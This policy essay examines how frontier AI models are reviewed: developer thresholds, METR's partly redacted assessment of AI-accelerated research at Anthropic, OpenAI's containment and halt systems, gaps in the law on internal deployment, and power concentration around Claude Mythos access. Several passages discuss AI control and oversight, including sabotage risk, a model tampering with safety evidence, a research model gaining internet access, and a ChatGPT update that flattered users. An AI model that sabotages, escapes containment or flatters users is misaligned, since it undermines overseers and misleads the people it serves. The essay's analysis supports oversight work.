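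The authorities that receive the assessments could see this build-up of power if the template had fields for the names of the supplier and the model. A clerk could count how many public bodies depend on each supplier and model in a few hours a year. An authority could then look more closely at any supplier whose failure would affect a large share of the country.

Of the cases so far, the platform duty is the clearest legal requirement to examine a private company's influence over politics. If a platform's owner adjusted its recommendations to favour one candidate, this would create a risk to elections that the company would have to assess. But the company's own staff write the assessment, and they are unlikely to name their owner as the danger.

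Outsiders would have to find the evidence, which is much harder than buying chargers. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes the Commission's attempt to deal with a recommendation algorithm. In November 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had not properly assessed how its feed can lead users through a long series of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. To prove something similar about an election, the Commission would have to show what the platform recommended to millions of people and what it would have recommended otherwise. The Commission has been investigating X's recommendation systems since December 2023 and widened that investigation in January 2026.

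## Repeated review of the most capable AI models

ChatGPT came under the EU's platform rules because of how many people use it, regardless of its model's capabilities. Other reviews track the capabilities of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time. Developers write most of these reviews themselves, under their own policies, a European code of practice and a California law.

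In 2026, outsiders learned more about how well these reviews work. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks investigating how fast Anthropic's models were improving. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for eleven days and then changed its rules.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

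Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names four abilities or uses that count as thresholds:

- The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons.
- It could replace the few experts who are able to develop new ones.
- People rely on it so much, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later global catastrophe.
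- It could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

For now, Anthropic tests research automation only in AI research. It counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects progress at double the old rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason.

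Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain, because gains in AI multiply from one year to the next. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the company would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Thresholds give testers something definite to look for. But the developer writes the threshold, runs the tests, decides whether a model has crossed it and can rewrite the policy afterwards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The argument has some merit, but every developer in a race can make it, so a threshold no longer guarantees that any of them will stop.

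### Risk reports and safety cases

A risk report is a developer's regular account of what its models can do, how they could cause harm and how well the safeguards work. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The 186-page report from August 2026 described "Model 2", which was more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and which Anthropic did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend (misalignment) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

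Regular reports can reveal failures that a company might otherwise not disclose. In August Anthropic also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons had not covered some contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted until April, so Anthropic published its February report while the filters were still off for those conversations.

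A safety case is more specific than a risk report. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and other dangerous facilities. An AI developer might argue that a model is safe to release because it can't help a novice make a weapon. If a later test shows that it can, the argument fails, and the developer needs a new one that relies on filters or restricted access. Reviewers can therefore use a good safety case to identify which findings should prompt another review.

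Anthropic expects arguments about sabotage to change in the same way. An early safety case can rely mostly on what the model cannot do, while a later one will need monitoring, restrictions on the model's access and evidence about how it tends to behave. By then, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis for the safety case, so reviewers will have to consider whether the model has tampered with the evidence about itself.

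### What starts a new review

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for their models. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies. The safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model. The developer also runs lighter tests during development at points it sets in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or when a new group of users gets access.

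California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit both sets of rules. The framework mainly covers released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model could get around human oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes when OpenAI has to review the framework again.

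| Review | By date | By event |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | Every three to six months | An outside review if a model is "highly capable" and the public report has significant redactions |
| OpenAI's governance framework | At least every 12 months | A material change in a model's abilities, or a new integration that raises risk |
| Model reports under the EU code | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions such as an unchanged model | Reason to think the argument for acceptable risk no longer holds |
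| SB 53 | Framework every year, and a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use normally every three months | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |

The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to check, but a review trigger based on it will probably catch fewer dangerous models over time. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals for governments, points out that developers may come to need less computing to train a dangerous model. It suggests that governments might later add a threshold based on a model's abilities. That would again raise the question of who measures those abilities, which METR's work at Anthropic shows is difficult to answer.

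### What METR saw at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no money from Anthropic, only free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

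Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models and was not given the chance. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. METR also disclosed that a member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

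Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The measurement they could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. That score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

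That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other reasonable methods of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said the figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

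Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. But the scores of later unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely. An outsider who waited for product launches would therefore have missed some of the best evidence.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI now accounted for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

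In informal polls, Anthropic staff gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. But *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a large speed-up for individuals could be consistent with a doubling for the company. Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and did not see the unredacted report.

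Cotra notes that a model's abilities improve with better algorithms and more computing. If computing grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done. Easy ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

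Cotra's answer of ten is close to the 12 in the polls, but the match is weak support for either number. People are bad at judging their own productivity, and Cotra's answer would change a lot if labour mattered somewhat more or less than computing.

### The evidence nobody else can check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses in the report that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The removed material includes estimates of progress on algorithms, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and a table describing what it had seen but could not discuss.

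Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said many of METR's conclusions matched McCandlish's own. The reason is partly fair, because it would be odd for a safety review to publish instructions for speeding up AI research. But the details are also commercially valuable, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove.

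METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Its earlier pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, had fewer such problems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which reviewed the AI agents they used internally. METR reported no important redactions beyond those it marked in the text.

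Someone with no stake in the company could read the full report and settle some of the doubt without publishing anything. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand the report. A government evaluator who read it could at least check whether the unpublished evidence supports the conclusions.

### What the August report understated

METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research a lot, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate there of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also said it was plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"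 would have told readers more.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader of the public report would have misjudged how close the company was to that threshold.

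The difference between "almost two" and "roughly two" matters because it can determine whether an outside review is compulsory. Anthropic's policy ties the research threshold to its definition of a "highly capable" model. A significantly redacted report on such a model must go to an independent reviewer, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research group on AI governance. The company therefore decides whether it has reached the threshold. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

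METR (2026) had raised a similar problem in its May review of Anthropic's February report, objecting that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR said the report relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse, and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research greatly before fully automating it. By November METR had found evidence of that kind of acceleration. This is the best argument in these cases for having the same outsiders review a developer repeatedly, since they can follow up on a weakness in its previous report.

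Anthropic changed its position within days of the November review. It had written in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it announced in an amended filing that it had done so. The company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. METR's review may have contributed, but Anthropic's own measurements also pointed toward the same conclusion.

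### OpenAI's pause and its new stages of review

OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and continually uses its strongest models to test the containment. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

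OpenAI also introduced safety cases, and now reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release. Many of the rules above start with a release, so the review before staff use is an improvement. Employees may rely on a model for months before the public can use it, or on one that is never released to the public, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

However, a review before staff use would have come too late for the incident that caused the pause, because the model was still in research. The internet ban and the halt system address that stage. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, these measures are control, while the stage reviews are oversight. A company needs control because a committee that meets before each stage can't react in 35 seconds, and it needs oversight to judge whether a model is ready for thousands of employees.

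The stages also don't cover changes within a stage. If OpenAI kept training a model that staff were already using, the model could become much more capable without moving to a new stage. A safety case could cover this by specifying which new abilities would invalidate it.

OpenAI still makes the final decisions itself. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of its own leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The pause shows that OpenAI will sometimes stop valuable work for a safety reason, but not how long it would wait if a competitor were about to overtake it.

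### How much can change between reviews

Some abilities grow so quickly that a review every few months may not be frequent enough. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently AI models chose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

An ability that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. At the rate in *TasteVal*, the ability grows 16-fold between yearly reviews (four doublings) and fourfold between half-yearly reviews (two doublings). The table also gives the results for half and twice that rate.

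| Time between reviews | Doubles every six months | Doubles every three months | Doubles every month and a half |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| Six months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| Three months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |

The calculation assumes that the ability keeps doubling at a constant rate, but *TasteVal* covers less than a year. It also assumes smooth growth, while an ability may jump when a developer finishes a new model and then stay flat for weeks. Danger also doesn't rise in proportion to efficiency. If a model becomes 16 times as efficient at choosing experiments, the danger might barely change, or it could rise suddenly once the model can complete a whole project alone.

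The wait for the review adds to the interval. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July, and METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after that period ended. An ability that doubles every three months would have more than doubled by then, so METR was judging models that Anthropic had probably already surpassed.

A regulator could instead require a new review whenever an ability has grown by a set amount, such as a doubling. At the rate in *TasteVal*, this would lead to four reviews a year. If growth sped up to a doubling every month and a half, the rule would lead to eight without being amended. If progress slowed, developers would have fewer reviews and less paperwork.

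A measured trigger works only if people agree on the measurement. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1, well below a doubling of the rate, to 2.9, well above it. Models also score close to the maximum on many tests, so they can improve without their scores rising much. A developer that knew the trigger could choose tests on which its models improved slowly. The trigger would also miss any ability that nobody thought to measure.

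Fixed review dates avoid these arguments, so follow-ups such as China's six-month rule are easy to enforce. The safest rule would be to review each model every three or six months, or sooner if a measured ability doubles, and to have an outside body choose some of the tests.

More frequent reviews would need more reviewers, but not an impossible number. METR's assessment took roughly 28 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at four companies would take about 440 person-weeks a year, or around ten full-time staff. They would cover only one question, the speed of AI research, and finding ten people with the right skills and no ties to the companies would be harder than paying them.

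### Who could stop a model

METR can publish its disagreement but can't block a model's release. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but the law gives no official the power to block a release.

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that the US federal government evaluate frontier models without being able to block their release. Evaluators without a veto could start work quickly, and no official could delay a useful product out of caution or favour one company over another. Developers might also share more with them. But the evaluators' influence would depend on whether the public could read their findings, as Axon's unpublished vote on armed drones showed.

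Anthropic went further the same month, proposing in its *Advanced AI Framework* that large developers publish risk reports at least every six months and regularly engage an evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would read the unredacted reports, have access to the most capable models and publish a review. METR had less access in the autumn, when it worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models.

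Anthropic also described how an agency could block or deter unsafe models, as an option for lawmakers to consider. The agency could act in four situations:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

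The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying more models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first. They could also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

That last limit would protect developers from an official with a grudge, but if a developer and its evaluator both rated a dangerous model as safe, the agency could do nothing, however strong its own evidence. Anthropic recognises that companies may look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that governments rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random. The limit on the agency should apply only if evaluators are assigned this way, because the scheme would depend on developers having no part in choosing them.

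The European Commission already has some of these powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers don't need its approval before releasing a model, so it will usually act after people have started using it. It can still look for its own evidence, as it did when it had a testing organisation buy chargers from Temu.

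Blocking a release also does little about the danger METR investigated. Anthropic's researchers work faster because they use its models inside the company, and they could keep using them even if a regulator blocked every release. The rules on internal use have large gaps.

### Jobs, public debate and dependence

Most of these reviews concern catastrophes. Anthropic's policy covers the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. The company's proposals for governments cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Job losses alone would not cross any of Anthropic's thresholds, even if a model working as intended put a million people out of work.

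The EU code is somewhat broader. It requires developers to assess harmful manipulation, including attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations, and to consider other risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Developers must test for manipulation as a danger the model creates, but no one has to assess whether public debate suffers when millions of people get honest answers from the same two or three chatbots.

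The companies study such effects themselves. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in 2025, sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of work they involve and by whether people hand over a whole task or work through it with the model. This shows what work people use AI for, but not whether anyone has lost a job or taken a pay cut. If a programmer hands half of each day's work to Claude, the data look the same whether the employer then hires more programmers or fewer.

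OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have studied emotional dependence on chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation and to text or voice, but participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have talked more.

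There is little sign that studies like these have delayed or stopped a release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users excessively. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its measurements and small user trials looked good. It withdrew the update within days, after complaints about the live product, and no long-term study of the update's effects played a part. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements were good.

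Six months later OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. This is the clearest example of a social effect becoming part of a release review. It was relatively easy to add because testers can see a model encouraging dependence in a single conversation, whereas they can't see its effect on employment that way. A developer could still publish a forecast of which kinds of work each major release was likely to change, and use the next risk report to compare that forecast with what employers had done.

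## Reviewing who gains power from AI

Developers test frontier models mainly for ways they could cause harm. A model can pass every test and still give its owner power that nobody else can match or check. Reviewers could try to limit that power when a company uses a model internally, when it decides who else may use it, or when it needs a public body's approval. Most of these limits are still proposals. The main exception is the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, where a company and a government had to decide who should get a powerful model first.

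### How AI could concentrate power

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme if AI helps one actor or a small group gain power, the actor or group uses it to severely disempower most people, and the new order is so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

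Even a company that sold 90% of the world's AI legal advice would fall far short of meeting these three conditions. But if reviewers waited until all three held, nobody could undo the result. Reviewers would have to act while others can still match or check the power, so they need to know how it builds up.

A developer could gain power by privately using a stronger model than others have. It could build that lead slowly, or quickly if its AI speeds up its own research. Someone could also gain power by stealing a model, seizing control of it, or secretly training it to be loyal to them.

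Companies can also gain power by controlling the supply of chips and computing capacity. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of AI chips by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These companies strongly influence who else can build or run a powerful model.

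AI could also let leaders act without many people's cooperation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that even dictators rely on supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and those supporters can desert them. A dictator with an automated army and police force would no longer face this risk. Stead and Hobbs apply the same reasoning to companies, whose leaders now depend on boards and senior staff. Replacing employees with AI would also weaken ethical review, which often depends on employees who report problems or threaten to leave.

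MacAskill and Moorhouse use a simple model to show how a small lead could become a large one even if the leader does nothing to hold others back. Suppose two economies follow the same path, but one is a year ahead. If each grows exponentially, with size e^*t* after *t* years, the leader is always e^(*t*+1) ÷ e^*t* = e times as large, or about 2.7 times. Now suppose AI makes the growth rate itself rise, so that the size is e^(*t*²). The ratio becomes e^((*t*+1)² − *t*²) = e^(2*t*+1), so the leader is about 20 times as large after one year and 150 times as large after two.

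The numbers are only an illustration. Real followers can copy the leader's ideas or buy its products, and no economy has ever grown like this. But the model shows that a reviewer can't assume a one-year lead will stay as harmless as it first looks.

### What the market figures show

The evidence from AI markets is mixed. The number of developers making language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The number of developers offering the best performance for a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually remains the best for its price for only a few months.

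The companies that supply those developers face much less competition. In 2023 Nvidia had about 90% of the market for the graphics chips that run most AI, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and expected to spend $660 billion in 2026. A start-up can enter the market for models fairly easily, but it will probably rent its computing power from a company that sells a rival model.

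Openly released models ease some of this pressure because start-ups can build on them cheaply. But AI agents use far more computing per task than chatbots, so customers' bills may rise even as prices fall. The OECD also warns that dominant firms could lobby to shape the rules in their favour.

These figures cover only models that people can buy, so they leave out Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 and any similar models at other companies. Competition for customers could look healthy while the leading developers' advantage from unreleased models grew.

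### Reviewing what companies do with their own models

A company whose AI improves its own software may advance without the usual outward signs, such as advertising for thousands of researchers or seeking land and power for a data centre. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, argues that a developer could gain enormous power this way before anyone outside noticed. In one of its scenarios, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model and gradually start using it for their own ends. This would involve fewer people and leave less of a paper trail than corporate abuse usually does.

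They propose several layers of protection, on the theory that one layer may catch what another misses:

- The developer tests a model before staff can use it, and sets limits according to the results.
- A usage policy lists who may use the model and for what.
- An oversight framework gives reviewers access to logs, audits and alerts about unusual use.
- Selected staff and government agencies receive information about the model's abilities, its users and its safeguards.
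- The company and the government agree on an emergency plan in case the other layers fail.

Two bodies would run the system. A team of employees would do the tests, apply the technical restrictions and write a report. A board of outside experts or government officials would read the report, decide whether staff may use the model at all, and write the usage policy.

Suppose a developer's lobbyists want to use an unreleased model to plan a campaign against a bill that would regulate the company. The team tests the model and finds it much better than human experts at changing people's minds. The board allows researchers to use it for software and safety work, but doesn't give the lobbyists access. If a researcher lends them an account, the usage policy has failed, but the logs may still contain requests for psychological profiles of legislators from a software team's account.

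This arrangement is weak because the company runs nearly all of it. The company chooses the test results that trigger restrictions, and it appoints the outside experts if the board is not made up of officials. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that an external board can fail if others have the authority to overrule or disband it, a problem that Axon's ethics board had. Stix and colleagues also want to tell the general public very little about internal models, to avoid intensifying the race between developers. Outsiders might therefore never find out if the board were too lenient.

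The report includes more direct tests for dangerous concentrations of power, called "coup evaluations", which would measure whether a model could help someone seize power and whether it would be willing to. It leaves the details to future research. No company seems to have adopted the full framework. OpenAI's new review of models before staff use them resembles one layer of it, but it assesses whether a model is safe, and a safe model could still help the lobbyists.

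### Gaps in the law on internal use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the law treats models that developers use themselves. It identifies three kinds of gap, as of January 2026, in the EU's rules, California's SB 53, New York's similar RAISE Act and a bill in the US Congress.

The rules often don't make clear which internal uses they cover. Both state laws require large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. The federal bill would ban developers from deploying a model without taking part in a government evaluation programme. However, it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not apply to a model used only inside it. The EU's AI Act probably covers much internal use, but the detailed report on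 a model is due only when the developer puts it on the market.

The timing of reports leaves another gap. The state laws call for quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but a developer can retrain an internal model every day and connect it to new tools. Each change may be too small to report under the developer's own criteria, even if the changes together make the model far more capable.

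Regulators also lack information. Under the federal bill, the Department of Energy could demand a model's code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), but it would first have to know which developers to ask. New York's law reduces this problem by making large developers register every two years, though the register doesn't show which models they use internally. California has protections for whistleblowers that New York's law lacks.

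Kwon and Casper suggest that a company's internal use of an AI model could trigger a review once the company relies on the model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. Officials would find either condition hard to verify. They could instead measure how much computing power the company uses to run the model, which is easier to check but is a weaker indicator of danger.

Even if all these gaps were closed, the summaries required by the state laws would miss most concentrated advantage, because they are about catastrophic risk. A developer could use an unreleased model to enter ten industries at once and drive its competitors out of business, and if the model stayed under control, there might be nothing to report. Lawmakers could require companies to state in the summaries what they use their best unreleased model for and how far it is ahead of anything the public can use.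 Competition authorities should see this information too.

### Who could use Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was too dangerous to release to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

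Anthropic offered the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use it too. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use. It wanted defenders to be able to fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials, but it chose the partners itself.

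In late April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to around 120. The White House opposed this because of security concerns, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* adds that officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint."

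In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the government. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations that met its security requirements and on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

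By then Anthropic was also preparing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of it with the same underlying abilities and stronger safeguards for general use. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Who decided |
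|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Eleven named partners and over 40 other organisations | Anthropic |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries | Anthropic, after working with the government and others |
| 12 June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No customers | The government barred foreigners, and Anthropic then cut off everyone |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | "Trusted partners" in the United States | The Commerce Department |
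| 1 July | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Approved users of Mythos 5, and the general public for Fable 5 | The government lifted its controls, and Anthropic restored access |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 and others | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access | Anthropic |

### How a restriction can favour the people it lets in

Anthropic had good reasons for the restriction, and many people outside the programme benefited. When a partner fixes a flaw in a web browser, everyone who uses the browser is safer. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

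But the partners also compete with companies that Anthropic did not choose. The OECD uses Mythos as an example of how early partnerships with large, established firms can "confer an undue competitive advantage". Two of the first partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. They could learn to work with the model and use it to improve those products months before a smaller rival could. By the time the rival got access, some of its customers might have signed long contracts with a partner. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also gained, because organisations in the programme could use Mythos through their cloud services.

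Nobody seems to have measured whether any partner won customers this way. The advantage may also have been short-lived, since Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Fable 5 narrowed the gap for most users sooner than that. It helped security firms less, because its safeguards were meant to prevent cybersecurity misuse.

A review of access could reduce the advantage without making the model available to everyone. The reviewer could make the developer publish its criteria, limit partners to defensive work, and hear appeals from organisations it turned away. It could also set a date when exclusive access ends. If there were more qualified applicants than places, a lottery would prevent the developer from favouring its business partners. Anthropic's system from October is an improvement because security teams can apply for access. In April the company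 suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run this kind of work, but six months later it was still running the programme itself.

Widening access is risky because each new user is another chance for someone to steal or misuse the model, and a reviewer can't undo a cyberattack. Careful checks also take time. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced security tools, far too many to assess as thoroughly as the first 50. Anyone who takes over from the developer in deciding who gets access also gains the power to favour some companies over others.

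### Attaching conditions to approval

A public body that can refuse approval can also set conditions for granting it. It might require a developer to offer its model to competitors on equal terms, let outside evaluators examine how it uses the model internally, or share any extraordinary profits.

The closest thing to a precedent is the government's decision to let some organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to GovCon Wire, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government on the risks and committed to developing standards for future releases. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that when the last controls ended, Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Holding the models back had evidently given the government some leverage.

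It used that leverage for security, though, and narrowed access for two weeks. Lutnick's letter reportedly gave neither the number of trusted partners nor the criteria for choosing them. Bove puts the number at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. So far, no developer seems to have had to share its profits or open its model to competitors to pass a review.

The best-known plan for sharing profits is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became extremely large compared with the world economy. Suppose the promise covers half of any yearly profit above 1% of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the company would owe nothing on its first $1.2 trillion. If it made $2 trillion, it would give away half of the remaining $800 billion, or $400 billion.

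The promise costs almost nothing today because no company earns anywhere near that much. Companies may be more willing to agree while none knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that agreements to share power are only feasible before AI causes an explosion in technological progress. A regulator could make signing the clause a condition of approval, although the clause was designed to be voluntary.

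A developer could avoid the clause by spending all its income on new data centres, which would keep its reported profit low even as it became more powerful. A company rich enough to owe $400 billion might also be too powerful for any court to make it pay. Companies can also abandon such promises long before they become that rich. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent, but it replaced the cap with ordinary shares in 2025.

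The Windfall Clause addresses inequality of wealth much better than inequality of power, because a company that paid everything the clause required would still decide who could use its models. A regulator worried about power would do better to require wider access and outside scrutiny.

### Whether review protects the largest companies

Critics object that these reviews could make the problem worse, because large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. METR's study of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. If a similar review cost $10,000 per person-week and every developer had to pay for four a year, each would spend $1.12 million a year. That is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $5 billion, but 22% for a start-up that brings in $5 million.

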